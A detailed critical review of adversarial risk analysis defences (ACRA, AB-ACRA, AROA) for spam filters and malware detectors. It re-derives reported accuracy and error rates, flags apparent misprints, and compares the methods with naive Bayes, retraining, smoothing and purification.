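The paper prints the false positive rate of naive Bayes as 0.680, which would mean that it flagged two-thirds of all legitimate mail. This can't be right. Spam makes up 39.4% of Spambase, so the accuracy follows from the two error rates:

accuracy = 1 − 0.394 × false negative rate − 0.606 × false positive rate

Naive Bayes under attack would have an accuracy of 39% at the printed rates of 0.500 and 0.680, but the same row of the table gives 76.1%. Changing the false positive rate from 0.680 to 0.068 gives 76.2%, which matches the printed accuracy apart from rounding. Dividing the false positive rate for clean mail by ten as well gives an accuracy of 88.4%, close to the printed 88.6%.

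Two other results suggest that the correct figure is 0.068. The axis on the chart of false positive rates in Naveiro Flores's thesis stops at 0.08. In the test with two added words, the paper reports 0.066 for naive Bayes on the same collection, and the number of added words can't affect the false positive rate because the attack doesn't alter legitimate mail. The printed standard deviation of 0.100 is probably a misprint for 0.010, since if the false positive rate varied by 10 points, accuracy on clean mail would vary by far more than the reported 0.9 points.

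The error appears again in the thesis and in the 2020 review of adversarial machine learning by Rios Insua and colleagues. It makes ACRA appear to cut false alarms from 68% of legitimate mail to 2%, when the real reduction, though still useful, is from about 7% to 2%.

### Larger penalties and vaguer beliefs

Naveiro and his co-authors repeated the test with penalties of −2, −5 and −10 for flagging a legitimate email, and report that ACRA's overall accuracy stayed above 90%. The attack reduced naive Bayes's performance more as the penalty grew. In the thesis's chart for the −10 penalty, the average utility axis runs from 0.1 to 0.4 for attacked naive Bayes, and from 0.5 to 0.8 for ACRA and for naive Bayes on clean mail.

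With that penalty, most of a filter's value comes from avoiding false positives. Raising the false positive rate by one percentage point lowers average utility by 0.067, while the same increase in the false negative rate lowers it by 0.008. ACRA flags fewer legitimate emails than naive Bayes, so its advantage over an unattacked naive Bayes filter should matter most to users who hate false positives.

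The researchers also varied k, which sets the defender's uncertainty about the spammer's beliefs, from 0.01 to 0.9. Both of ACRA's error rates rose with k. They reasonably conclude that a defender who knows more about her opponent protects herself better. But the spammer in this test always holds the belief at the centre of the defender's distribution, so the smallest k was bound to do well. The result doesn't help a defender choose k when she is unsure that the centre is right.

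### Why did ACRA beat naive Bayes on clean mail?

ACRA's accuracy on attacked mail was 91.9%, higher than the 88.6% naive Bayes achieved on clean mail. This is surprising because an attack should make filtering harder. In a typical test set, ACRA makes about 40 fewer errors, and about 34 of those are legitimate emails that naive Bayes flags and ACRA delivers. ACRA also misses about six fewer spam emails, but that difference is well within the variation between splits.

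Like Dalvi and colleagues, Naveiro and colleagues attribute the drop in false alarms to undisguised mail becoming less suspicious when almost every spammer adds a good word.

They also mention a more general explanation from Ian Goodfellow and colleagues, who argued in 2015 that allowing for an adversary can act like regularisation, which discourages a model from fitting its training data too closely. That seems a poor explanation here, because ACRA uses naive Bayes as trained on clean mail and changes only what happens after training. The explanation based on the spammer's behaviour fits the results better.

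It also means that the advantage depends on spammers attacking nearly all the time. The two-word example from earlier shows how much. Suppose again that 1,000 messages arrive, 400 of them spam, and that the two kinds of error are equally bad. The table counts the errors of three filters that make different assumptions about how often spammers add "seminar" to a message that has only "prize". Naive Bayes in effect assumes that they never do.

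| Share of spammers who really add the word | Naive Bayes (assumes 0%) | ACRA, assuming 70% | ACRA, assuming 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (clean mail) | 172 | 200 | 428 |
| 40% | 287 | 200 | 313 |
| 70% | 374 | 200 | 226 |
| 90% | 431 | 200 | 169 |
| 100% | 460 | 200 | 140 |

If every spammer adds the word, a filter that expects this makes 140 errors, fewer than the 172 that naive Bayes makes on clean mail. This predictable change makes the spam easier to recognise because it puts all the spammers' "prize" messages into one group, where they heavily outnumber the legitimate messages with the same words.

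The same filter makes 428 errors on unaltered mail, because it delivers every message with only "prize", and such messages make up 72% of unaltered spam. The more cautious filter flags every message with "prize", so it makes 200 errors whatever the spammers do.

On Spambase, the researchers tested naive Bayes on both clean and attacked mail, but ACRA only on attacked mail. Their results therefore don't show that ACRA does better when nobody attacks, though a reader could easily take that from their statement that it outperforms naive Bayes "both in tainted and untainted data". In the example, both versions of ACRA do worse than naive Bayes on clean mail, one of them much worse.

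The authors say the simulated spammer is very unlikely to leave a message alone, because adding a word reduces his gain only slightly. With their settings, this holds for messages he expects the filter to catch. If he thinks a message has a 10% chance of delivery, he will add a word that raises the chance above about 13%. But if he thinks the chance is already 78% or more, he never adds anything, since even certain delivery wouldn't make up for the reduced gain. He therefore disguises nearly all the spam that would look suspicious, which lets ACRA clear legitimate mail that looks suspicious.

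Some real spammers probably don't disguise their messages. A test that left a fifth or half of the spam unaltered would have been easy to add, and would have better shown how the filter might perform in use.

### Two added words

The paper also reports a test on three email collections, with a spammer who can add up to two words. The collections include Ling-Spam, which Dalvi and colleagues also used, and Enron-Spam, which contains mail from the energy company Enron. To save time, ACRA used a random sample half the size of the set of candidate originals.

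| Collection | Filter | Accuracy | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spambase | ACRA | 90.4% | 3.7% | 18.7% |
| Spambase | Naive Bayes | 72.4% | 6.6% | 60.1% |
| Enron-Spam | ACRA | 82.4% | 13.2% | 30.5% |
| Enron-Spam | Naive Bayes | 53.4% | 28.3% | 100% |
| Ling-Spam | ACRA | 95.8% | 3.9% | 5.7% |
| Ling-Spam | Naive Bayes | 80.0% | 4.0% | 100% |

Two words are enough to get every spam email past naive Bayes on Enron-Spam and Ling-Spam. The user would then be better off with no filter, because naive Bayes still flags some legitimate mail. The error rates imply that about 25% of the Enron-Spam test mail is spam, so delivering everything would give an accuracy of about 75%, compared with 53.4% for naive Bayes. On Ling-Spam, delivering everything would give about 83%, compared with 80.0% for naive Bayes.

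ACRA beats both alternatives on all three collections, most convincingly on Ling-Spam, where it misses only about one spam email in 18. On Enron-Spam it is only about 8 points better than delivering everything, and it flags more than one legitimate email in eight, which few people would accept. Much of that weakness probably comes from the underlying naive Bayes model. Naive Bayes flags 28.3% of legitimate Enron mail whether or not anyone attacks, so its probabilities for clean mail must be poor to begin with, and modelling the attacker can't correct them.

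ACRA's advantage over clean naive Bayes in false positives also does not hold on every dataset. ACRA roughly halves the false positive rate on Enron-Spam and nearly halves it on Spambase, but on Ling-Spam the two filters' rates are almost identical, at 3.9% and 4.0%. The paper gives no clean-mail results for Enron-Spam or Ling-Spam, so readers can't tell how much of the attack's damage ACRA repaired on those two.

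The Spambase row seems to contain another misprint. For naive Bayes, the paper gives a standard deviation of 2.2 points for the false negative rate and 8.8 points for accuracy. That much variation in missed spam could account for less than a point of the variation in accuracy, and the false positives vary even less. A standard deviation of 22 points for the false negative rate would fit, and it would also be close to the 25 points in the one-word test. The averages are consistent with one another on all three collections.

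### What if the defender is wrong about the spammer's beliefs?

In the tests so far, the defender's best guess about everything was correct. Naveiro and colleagues then changed what the spammer believes about his chance of being flagged, which they consider the hardest thing about him to judge. They compared ACRA with what they call the game-theoretic solution, in which the defender treats the spammer's belief as a single number that both sides know. Both methods use the same sum over candidate originals and the same naive Bayes probabilities.

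The rival is therefore a version of ACRA without the uncertainty about the spammer's belief. The paper doesn't run the algorithm of Dalvi and colleagues. The design is a good test of whether allowing for uncertainty helps, because both defenders start from the same guess and differ only in how certain they are of it. It provides much less evidence about how ACRA compares with game theory in general.

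In the first version of the experiment, the researchers drew the spammer's belief from a beta distribution centred on the defender's guess. They varied its spread with a parameter k_A, which works like the defender's k. The spammer's belief matches the defender's guess almost exactly when k_A is close to 0, but may be quite different when k_A is large. They ran the comparison for many combinations of k and k_A.

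When k_A and k were both small, the two methods performed about equally well, as expected, because ACRA with very little uncertainty is almost the same classifier as its rival. When k_A was small and k was large, ACRA did worse because it accounted for kinds of spammers that weren't present. When k_A was large, ACRA did better because the rival's sum more often left out the true original message.

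The two-word example has the same pattern. If more than about 79% of spammers add the word, the filter that is certain of an attack makes fewer errors than the one that assumes a 70% chance of attack. If fewer do, it makes more. Allowing for doubt protects the filter when spammers don't add the word, but it also causes more false alarms.

The authors note that their test may favour ACRA, because the experiment draws the spammer's belief from a beta distribution and ACRA also models that belief with one. In the second version, they set the spammer's belief to the defender's guess plus a random number between −k_A and k_A, with every value equally likely. ACRA was again more robust than its rival.

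The second version is also a harder test because it can move the spammer's estimate further. If the defender thinks the spammer sees a 99% chance of being flagged, ACRA's beta distribution is so narrow that the first version can hardly change that estimate. When k_A is 0.2, the second can lower it to 79%, which is practically impossible under ACRA's distribution. It could also push the estimate above 100%, and the researchers don't say how they handled such cases.

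ACRA's accuracy stayed above 89% for every combination of k and k_A in the first version and above 87% in the second. In the first version, it always beat attacked naive Bayes. An accuracy of 87% is well above the 76.1% of attacked naive Bayes in the main test, but slightly below the 88.6% that naive Bayes reaches on clean mail. ACRA can therefore lose its advantage over an unattacked filter when the spammer's beliefs differ enough from the defender's best guess. In a typical test set, 87% accuracy means about 150 errors, compared with 93 when that guess is right.

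### Does this settle the argument about common knowledge?

The experiment suggests that a defender who isn't sure what a spammer believes does better to use a range of possible beliefs than to guess one and treat it as fact, unless that guess is nearly right. She also has to avoid making the range much too wide.

In both versions, the spammer's belief varies around the defender's guess, so she is right on average. It would be more worrying if his beliefs all differed from her guess in the same direction. For example, he might think he is facing plain naive Bayes when she expects him to allow for her defence. In the two-word example, switching between such beliefs changed the attack probability from 0 to 1. With such a mistake, ACRA and its rival would both centre their estimates on the wrong value, and a wider distribution would help only if it included the true one.

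The spammer's gains, his cost of adding a word and his attitude to risk are also always set to the central values of ACRA's distributions. The paper does not test a defender who overestimates the cost of adding a word by a factor of five, or who thinks the spammer avoids risk when he seeks it.

The result is compatible with game theory, since the defender in a Bayesian game would not rule out a spammer just for holding a slightly unusual belief. The more interesting disagreement is over whether the attacker knows the distribution the defender is using, as Bayesian games assume and ACRA does not. The experiment can't settle this because the game-theoretic classifier it tested uses no such distribution.

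### How strong was the competition?

Naive Bayes is a weak baseline in these tests because it has no information about the attack, while ACRA has an almost exact description of the attacker. A fairer comparison would use naive Bayes retrained on recent mail that includes the altered spam. In the two-word example, if 70% of spammers add "seminar", a retrained naive Bayes filter gives a spam probability of 76% to a message with both words and 68% to one with only "prize". It flags both and delivers the other two kinds of message, so it classifies every message as ACRA does and makes the same 200 errors.

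Retraining has a serious drawback because someone must first collect and label enough attacked mail, while ACRA can be used before the first attack arrives. But the 2019 paper doesn't test whether ACRA adds anything for a defender who already has a supply of freshly labelled spam.

Other classifiers are also more accurate than naive Bayes on clean mail. In a later test on Spambase, Rios Insua and colleagues compared four undefended classifiers and averaged the results over ten splits of the data. Their attacker could add or remove up to two words without penalty.

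| Undefended classifier | Accuracy on clean mail | Accuracy on attacked mail |
|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 89.1% | 77.4% |
| Neural network (two layers) | 90.5% | 76.4% |
| Logistic regression | 92.8% | 68.1% |
| Random forest | 94.6% | 66.3% |

Naive Bayes is the least accurate of the four classifiers on clean mail, so ACRA's advantage over it there is less impressive than it sounds. Logistic regression and the random forest both score higher on clean mail than ACRA's 91.9% in the one-word test. Under attack, the ranking of the four reverses. None of them gets close to the 90.4% that ACRA reached on Spambase against two added words, although the attacks differed too much for a direct comparison.

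Naive Bayes was 77.4% accurate against this attacker but only 72.4% accurate against the one in the 2019 paper, who could add words but not remove them. This attacker has more options and no penalty for changing messages, so he should do at least as much harm if he uses those options well. The difference may be partly chance, since the 2019 figure varied by almost 9 points between splits. The two simulated spammers may also choose their words differently, in which case the accuracy of an undefended filter and the size of ACRA's advantage both depend heavily on how the experimenters simulate the attacker.

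This later test and the further spam example in *Contributions to Large Scale Bayesian Inference and Adversarial Machine Learning* come from the same research group as ACRA. Naveiro and colleagues have published the code for their 2019 experiments, and Spambase is public. Another group could therefore rerun the tests with a retrained naive Bayes filter, with some of the spam left unaltered, or with a spammer who probes the finished filter before choosing his word.

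## How well did the defence work on malware?

The spam tests suited ACRA well because they had two classes and a generative model. But a malware detector often has to identify the kind of malware, and its underlying model may be discriminative. Two studies tested the approach on Windows malware, one using AB-ACRA against changes to a file's list of features and the other using a version of ACRA against files that a real obfuscation program had rewritten.

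### Trojans, adware, viruses and benign files

The detector in *Protecting Classifiers From Attacks. A Bayesian Approach* sorts files into four classes: trojans (which pose as useful software), adware (which shows unwanted advertisements), viruses (which copy themselves into other files) and benign programs. It describes each file by 76 yes/no features. Its underlying model is multinomial regression, which extends logistic regression to more than two classes.

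The researchers first measured how much damage an attack does when the detector has no defence. They repeated the experiment ten times.

| Features altered | Accuracy of the undefended detector |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| 1 | 53% |
| 2 | 51% |
| 3 | 45% |
| 4 | 42% |

The first change lowers accuracy by 16 points, out of a total drop of 27 points after four changes. This is plausible for a detector that misclassifies about three files in ten before any changes. Many files must lie so close to the boundary between two classes that altering one feature moves them across.

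The next experiment tested defences against an attacker who alters one feature. The third row of the table shows a simpler alternative to AB-ACRA, which averages over every instance one change away.

| Detector | Test files | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | clean | 68% |
| Undefended | attacked | 52% |
| Equal-weight average over neighbours | attacked | 52% |
| AB-ACRA | attacked | 66% |

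AB-ACRA recovers 14 of the 16 percentage points of accuracy lost to the attack. The undefended detector mislabels 320 of 1,000 test files when they are clean and 480 when they are attacked, while AB-ACRA mislabels 340 of the attacked files. That is a large improvement, but a detector that is wrong about a third of the time is still poor. As with Enron-Spam, the defence can't make up for a weak underlying model.

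These figures come from the April 2020 preprint. The 2024 article by Gallego and colleagues also gives malware detection as an application, but the two versions differ in other ways, so the figures may not apply to the later one.

Accuracy with four classes is also an awkward measure of security. Labelling a trojan as a virus counts as the same error as labelling it benign, although an antivirus program would block the file in the first case and let it through in the second. The fall from 68% to 52% could therefore mean that much more malware gets through, or it could partly mean that the detector more often mislabels one kind of malware as another.

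With only one innocent class, the attacker's choice depends entirely on his beliefs about the detector, so the experiment tests a model of what malware writers believe. It can't show whether a defender would benefit from guessing how much malware writers earn from a successful infection or how much effort a disguise takes.

The averaging step may also have lowered AB-ACRA's score, since discarding the class labels does the most harm when the underlying classifier's predictions are often uncertain, as they probably are here. A version that kept the labels might have scored higher than 66%, and it would have been easy to try.

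### Why did the simpler average fail?

The rival defence had an accuracy of 52% under attack, the same as with no defence. It runs the detector on all 76 instances that differ from the observed one in a single feature, then averages the results. If the attacker altered one feature, the original is among those 76, so the defence can take it into account without a model of the attacker.

But only one of those 76 neighbours undoes the attack. Suppose the detector would have given a file the first set of probabilities below before the attack and gives it the second set afterwards, and that the other 75 neighbours look, on average, just like the observed file.

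| | Trojan | Benign | Adware | Virus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original file | 80% | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Observed file | 40% | 50% | 5% | 5% |
| Average of the 76 neighbours | 40.5% | 49.5% | 5% | 5% |

The average moves by half a percentage point, and the detector still labels the file benign. The true original would need a weight of more than 12.5% to change the label, but it gets 1/76, or 1.3%. If the attacker alters two features, there are 2,850 instances at that distance, and with four there are about 1.3 million, so the weight of the true original soon becomes negligible.

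A model of the attacker helps because it makes the weights unequal. Suppose the attacker would turn the true original into the observed file with probability 0.5, but would turn each of the other 75 neighbours into it with probability only 0.005. If all 76 are equally common among clean files, and we ignore the possibility that nobody altered the file, the true original gets a weight of 0.5/(0.5 + 75 × 0.005), or 57%. The weighted average is then about 63% trojan and 27% benign, so the detector gets the label right.

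Modelling the attacker may not account for all of the 14-point gap between the two defences, because AB-ACRA also draws its originals from a model of clean files. A neighbour with a combination of features that hardly any real program has will almost never be drawn, whatever the defender believes about the attacker. The equal-weight average counts that neighbour as much as any other.

AB-ACRA's summary of 12 features also gives some protection without a model of the attacker, because altering one of the other 64 features doesn't affect which draws the routine keeps. How much this contributed depends on how often the attacks altered one of the 12, and a capable attacker would alter the feature that helps him most, whether or not it is in the summary.

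The tolerance also makes the results harder to interpret. An attack that alters one summary feature moves the file a distance of 1, so a routine that accepts draws at distance 1 will keep unaltered copies of the true original as well as simulated attacks that reproduce the observed file. A looser tolerance therefore makes the defence depend less on its model of the attacker. Drawing more originals makes the average steadier, but it doesn't separate the unaltered copies from the simulated attacks.

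Another run with the simulated attack switched off would help show how much the attacker model contributes. The defender could keep the same clean data, 12 features and tolerance, and the routine would just look for clean files resembling the observed one. A score near 66% would mean that the attacker model adds very little, while a score near 52% would mean that it accounts for most of the improvement. This would be a more informative comparison than the equal-weight average.

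### Smoothing and purification

Two well-known defences also average over altered inputs or try to restore them, and the defender can use either without knowing what the attacker wants. In randomised smoothing, the defender makes many noisy copies of the input, classifies each one and takes a vote. When the features are yes/no, the noise flips a few at random.

Smoothing resembles the equal-weight average that failed, but it works differently. Even at the best flipping rate, only about one noisy copy in 205 undoes a one-feature attack on a 76-feature input and leaves everything else alone, so smoothing doesn't find the original either. It relies on a classifier, usually one trained on noisy examples, whose output doesn't depend much on any single feature. If one label wins the vote by a wide enough margin, smoothing guarantees that no attack that changes fewer than a certain number of features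 can overturn the result. The equal-weight average has no such guarantee, so its failure is not much evidence against smoothing.

AB-ACRA gives no such guarantee, but it can use information about the attacker that smoothing ignores. Smoothing treats changes that no malware writer would make the same as the changes they prefer. This is a sensible precaution when the defender knows little about the attacker, but it wastes useful information when she knows a lot.

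Input purification is closer to AB-ACRA. It uses a model of clean data to turn a suspicious input into a more typical one, then classifies the result. Its weakness is that the most typical nearby input may not be the one the attacker started from.

The two-word spam filter shows how purification can go wrong. Suppose spam makes up 20% of mail instead of 40%, and a message arrives with both "prize" and "seminar". Among clean messages, 32.4% have only "seminar" and 22.4% have only "prize". A crude purifier that replaces a message with the most common version that differs by one word would delete "prize", the one word that suggests spam, and put the probability of spam at 1.2%. Without purification, naive Bayes gives 16.7%. ACRA excludes the version with only "seminar" because the spammer can't add "prize", and with an attack probability of 0.7 it gives 59.3%. Real purification methods are more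 sophisticated, but they also restore what is typical of clean data, without accounting for which changes would have helped an attacker.

### A program that rewrites malware

An attack on a list of features is easy to simulate, but a real attacker must also produce a working file with those features. Evading a malware detector without changing what the program does requires specific transformations (Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz, 2025, *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*). The second study avoids this difficulty because its attack changes the program files directly.

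Redondo and Ríos Insua, who both also worked on ACRA and AB-ACRA, used an open-source tool called metame in *Protecting from Malware Obfuscation Attacks through Adversarial Risk Analysis* (2019; published in *Risk Analysis* in 2020). Metame is a metamorphic engine, which rewrites a whole program so that each copy has different code but behaves the same. Older malware hid by encrypting its body, until antivirus tools learned to recognise the encryption loop. Metamorphic malware has no such fixed code for those tools to find.

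The tool first disassembles the program, translating it into a list of elementary instructions. It then replaces some instructions of six types with equivalents. For example, a program can set a register (a small storage slot in the processor) to zero by combining it with itself using *xor* or by subtracting it from itself using *sub*. When metame replaces *xor* with *sub*, the program contains fewer *xor* and more *sub* instructions but does exactly what it did before.

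Redondo and Ríos Insua ran metame on 3,000 files and counted how often it modified each feature. They also ran it on one file 100 times in a row. The counts of some instructions, such as *push* and *pop*, practically stopped changing after 13 runs, while those of *xor* and *sub* kept changing throughout. Malware writers who use the tool repeatedly can therefore keep producing new versions, though only some of the features will differ.

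### What did the standard detectors achieve?

The study's detector is a hybrid, meaning that it examines both the file and its behaviour. It takes 1,068 static features from the file without running it. Of these, 794 record calls to operating system functions and 94 record types of instruction. Others include the file's size, header fields and entropy, a measure of how random its contents look.

For the dynamic features, the researchers ran each program for two minutes in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it could do no harm. They recorded 12 things about its behaviour, including how many files it read or deleted and which libraries it loaded.

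They took malware from two collections, VxHeaven and VirusTotal, which is about five years more recent. The benign files were 542 programs from clean copies of Windows 7 and 8. In each of 1,000 rounds, they combined these with 542 randomly chosen malware files, trained a naive Bayes detector on 80% of the total and tested it on the rest. For comparison, they give the result of O'Kane, Sezer and McLaughlin's earlier detector, a support vector machine that uses the instructions a program executes.

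| Detector | Malware from | Accuracy | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Kane and colleagues | VxHeaven | 86% | – | 15% |
| Naive Bayes | VxHeaven | 93% | 11% | 2% |
| Naive Bayes | VirusTotal | 86% | 21% | 3% |

With equal numbers of malicious and benign files, the error rates of 21% and 3% in the last row imply an accuracy of 88%, not the listed 86%. This small gap doesn't affect the comparison much.

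The detector did worse on newer malware even before the researchers disguised it. They suggest that programming languages and styles had changed over those five years and that new obfuscation tools had appeared. The benign files were the same in both tests, so the drop must come from the malware. Newer malware seems to look more like ordinary software, so the detector had to treat more ordinary software as suspicious.

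All the benign files came with Windows, so the false positive rates are hard to generalise to other software. The detector may have partly learned to distinguish Microsoft's programs from everyone else's. It might well be more likely to flag a small firm's accounting software as malware than any of the benign files in the test.

When the researchers trained naive Bayes on unobfuscated VirusTotal malware and tested it on versions that metame had rewritten, accuracy fell by about 31%. It fell from 86% to about 55% if they mean percentage points, or to about 59% if they mean a proportion of the original accuracy, compared with 50% for random guessing.

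The fall is surprisingly large, given that metame doesn't change the program's behaviour and so doesn't affect the dynamic features. The 1,068 static features probably outweighed the 12 dynamic ones, because naive Bayes doesn't account for some features being harder to fake.

### A cheap repair

Before adding a model of the attacker, Redondo and Ríos Insua tried representing each feature as a continuous quantity, a count, or a yes/no value, and the yes/no version did best.

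They attribute this to the assumptions behind each version of naive Bayes, and there's also a more concrete reason to expect it. Suppose metame replaces 20 of a file's 50 *xor* instructions. The count falls from 50 to 30, which may change the odds considerably, but the file still contains *xor* instructions, so the yes/no feature for *xor* stays the same. To change a yes/no feature, the attacker would have to remove every instruction of one type or add a type the file didn't contain.

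With about 120 of these features, naive Bayes reached around 80% accuracy, and with about 220 it reached around 85%. If these results are for obfuscated malware, as the order of the experiments suggests, changing the encoding was enough to bring accuracy back to within a point or so of the 86% achieved before the attack, without modelling the attacker's beliefs. A more elaborate defence could then recover little more.

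### The detector that models the obfuscator

The paper's own defence, AROA (adversarial risk analysis for obfuscation attacks), uses ACRA's decision rule with yes/no features. The attacker gets a utility of 1 if the detector accepts his malware and 0 if it stops it, with no deduction for obfuscation. He therefore chooses the change he thinks is most likely to get the malware through, so his choice depends entirely on his beliefs, as in the AB-ACRA study. The defender centres her model of those beliefs on a formula much like the one from the spam tests.

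AROA assumes that the attacker can turn any combination of noes into yeses, so the original of a received file could be any version with some, all or none of its yeses turned back into noes. A file with 100 yeses has 2¹⁰⁰ possible originals, around 10³⁰. To keep the computation manageable, the researchers drew at most 300 originals at random, considered 20 attacks, and simulated 700 attackers.

The paper gives the beta distribution for the attacker's belief a variance of 0.25, which can't be right. A quantity between 0 and 1 with mean r has a variance of at most r(1 − r), which is never more than 0.25. The variance reaches 0.25 only if the quantity is always exactly 0 or 1, with equal probability, and no beta distribution does this. For a mean of 0.8, the two parameters would have to add up to −0.36, but both must be positive. The figure may be a standard deviation, or a fraction of the largest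 variance allowed, like ACRA's k. Anyone repeating the experiment should check the published code first.

AROA was more accurate against obfuscated malware than the best version of naive Bayes, but the paper shows the size of the advantage only in a chart. The researchers report the best results from many combinations of settings. They describe a training set and a test set but no third set for choosing among the settings, so the advantage is probably somewhat overstated. However, they also used the best encoding for naive Bayes.

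A further test scored a correct label 1, a false alarm 0 and a missed malware file −5. This reverses the priorities of the spam tests, since one infection can do far more damage than a blocked program. By the threshold rule from the first section, the detector should flag a file when the odds of malware exceed (1 − 0)/(1 + 5), or one to six, a probability of about 14%.

AROA again beat naive Bayes in accuracy and in average utility, which is the more relevant measure here. The authors thought the advantage in utility was perhaps even more marked, though they based this on only 40 experiments. A detector that flags everything would have been a useful comparison. With equal numbers of malicious and benign files, that detector has an average utility of 0.5, while one that mislabels 15% of each class has only 0.475. Flagging everything would do much worse on a real computer, which contains far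 more benign files than malicious ones.

### An attacker who doesn't match the model

The spam tests used simulated attackers whose beliefs and gains were at or near the defender's best guess. Metame instead swaps instructions according to fixed rules, whatever the detector does. It has no beliefs about the detector and doesn't choose the most useful disguise. The AROA experiment is a rare case in which the attack didn't come from the defender's model, so it's encouraging that the defence helped at all.

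The mismatch extends beyond beliefs to the changes an attacker can make. AROA only allows for attackers who change features from absent to present, but Metame can also do the reverse, for example when it replaces the only *xor* instruction in a program. The true original then isn't among the candidates, so no amount of sampling will find it.

Even if the original file is among the 10³⁰ candidates, a random sample of 300 has practically no chance of including it. If every combination is equally likely, the average draw also removes half of the file's yeses, probably far more than metame would have added. So AROA is unlikely to have worked by recovering what these files looked like before obfuscation.

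The defence may have worked by making the detector more likely to flag malware-like files in general, since summing over 300 possible originals can raise the probability of malware but doesn't change the benign figure. If so, false positives should rise as missed malware falls. The two error rates would show whether this happened, but the paper reports only accuracy and utility for AROA.

For a known tool, the defender can estimate the attack probabilities more directly, without modelling the attacker's beliefs. She can run the tool on known malware and count the changes it makes, as Redondo and Ríos Insua did with 3,000 files. If it introduces a *sub* instruction into 30% of the programs that lack one, then 0.3 is a good estimate of the probability of that change. The model of a deliberate attacker is still useful for predicting which tool he'll pick, or how he'll respond once detectors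 have adapted to metame.

ICMAT's *Protecting from Malware Obfuscation Attacks through Adversarial Risk Analysis* (2020), a summary by the institute where both authors work, criticises earlier methods because they tend to ignore the adaptive adversaries behind such attacks. This is fair, but this experiment doesn't include an adaptive adversary either, since nobody adjusted metame after seeing what AROA caught.

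### Which rivals were missing?

Neither study tested a classifier like that of Dalvi and colleagues. The AB-ACRA study compared its method with an undefended detector and the equal-weight average, and the AROA study compared its own with naive Bayes. The thesis by Naveiro Flores likewise makes the game-theoretic comparison in its spam experiments, while its malware chart compares AB-ACRA with logistic regression.

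The comparison would have been fairly easy in the AROA study, because its detector is naive Bayes with two classes and yes/no features, as the 2004 algorithm requires. The researchers would only have had to assign a penalty to each change the attacker could make. For AB-ACRA, they could have fixed the attacker's belief at a single value, as Naveiro and colleagues did for spam. The malware results support modelling the attacker rather than ignoring him, but they don't show that accounting for uncertainty about him helps, which is the main argument for these methods over game theory.

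The experiment also lacked a comparison with retraining, and the case for including one is stronger here than it was for spam. A spam filter's owner has to wait for altered messages to arrive and then label them, whereas a malware analyst can download metame, run it on known malware and add the correctly labelled results to the training data the same day. Redondo and Ríos Insua had thousands of obfuscated files, so they could have trained naive Bayes on some of them and tested it on the rest. That detector might have been hard to beat on files altered by metame, though it would have had no defence against tools not represented in its training data.

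## How much computing does each decision take?

Naive Bayes classifies an email by multiplying 54 numbers for each class, which takes a computer almost no time. ACRA takes far longer because it simulates the attacker separately for every original the email may have come from. Naveiro and colleagues acknowledge that the basic version can be extremely slow when the defender assumes little about the attacker, and suggest several ways to speed it up.

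### Three nested loops

The program goes through the candidate originals one at a time. For each, it simulates K attackers, and each simulated attacker compares the expected utility of every change he could make. If G is the cost of solving one attacker's problem, then

cost of one decision = number of candidate originals × K × G

G itself grows with the number of changes available to the attacker.

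Suppose an email contains 20 of the 54 listed words, and the spammer can add up to two. He may have added none of the 20 words, any one of them or any two, so there are 1 + 20 + 190 = 211 candidate originals. If the original already had all 20 words, 34 were missing, and the spammer had 1 + 34 + 561 = 596 options. If it had only 18, he had 667. Simulating 1,000 spammers for each original takes about 140 million utility evaluations in total. In the paper's routine, each evaluation uses five random draws.

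At ten million evaluations a second, this email would take 14 seconds. Repeating the main spam experiment, with 100 rounds of about 1,150 test emails, would take 19 days if every email took that long.

| Most words the spammer can add | Candidate originals | Utility evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 755,000 |
| 2 | 211 | 140 million |
| 3 | 1,351 | 11.3 billion |

The amount of computing rises steeply because each extra word increases both the number of candidate originals and the number of options for each one. With no limit on added words, the email would have over a million candidate originals, and even the spammer with the fewest options would have 17 billion to compare.

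AB-ACRA doesn't go through the candidate originals, so its cost depends instead on how many simulations it needs for each match.

### Ruling out some attacks

The simplest way to reduce the computation is to consider fewer attacks. Naveiro and colleagues suggest limiting the number of added words, or assuming that the spammer can't alter certain words. Suppose he can add only 27 of the 54 words, and ten of those 27 are among the 20 in the email. The number of candidate originals then falls from 211 to 56, and the total number of evaluations falls by a factor of 13, from 140 million to about 10.5 million.

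This saving depends on the defender being right about the restriction. The remaining remedies keep all the candidates but allow some error in the calculation.

### Sampling the originals

ACRA flags a message when the weighted sum over the candidate originals exceeds a threshold t. The defender can estimate that sum from a random sample. If she draws typical spam from P(x | malicious) and averages the attack probabilities, nearly all the draws will count as zero, because almost none of them could have become the email she received.

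Importance sampling means drawing from a more useful distribution and correcting for the change. Here, the defender draws only from the candidate originals, in proportion to P(x | malicious). Let Q be the total of P(x | malicious) over all of them. Her estimate is then

Q × average attack probability of the originals drawn

In the two-word example, a message with "prize" and "seminar" has two candidate originals. Among unaltered spam, the version with only "prize" has probability 0.72 and the version with both words has probability 0.08, so Q is 0.80. Sampling therefore draws the first version 90% of the time and the second 10% of the time. Their attack probabilities are 0.7 and 1, so the average approaches 0.73 over many draws. Multiplying 0.73 by Q gives 0.584, the same as the full sum.

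With N draws, the amount of computation falls to N × K × G. The paper says this eliminates the dependence on the number of candidates, which is true of the simulations, but the defender still has to compute Q over the whole set. This is easy with naive Bayes. If the spammer can add any number of words, Q is the probability that a spam message lacks all the words missing from the email, since each word present may or may not have been there originally. Computing Q could be slow with a more complicated generative model.

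Attack probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so with 100 draws the standard error of the estimate is at most 5% of Q, however many candidates there are. A fixed sample of 100 would therefore work about as well for 1,351 candidates as for 211. Naveiro and colleagues instead set the number of draws, N, to a fraction of the number of candidates in their tests, so the amount of computing still grew with the number of candidates.

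### A margin for error, and a mistake in it

Because the estimate is uncertain, the filter flags a message only if the estimate exceeds t by two standard deviations. It checks this after every draw and stops as soon as the condition holds. If the condition never holds, the filter delivers the message.

The formula they print for the deviation is

√[(Σ Q² pᵢ² − N × estimate²) / (N − 1)]

where pᵢ is the attack probability of the i-th original drawn. This is the standard deviation of the single terms Q·pᵢ. The estimate is an average of N such terms, so its own standard deviation is smaller by a factor of √N. The printed margin is five times too wide with 25 draws and ten times too wide with 100, and taking more draws doesn't narrow it.

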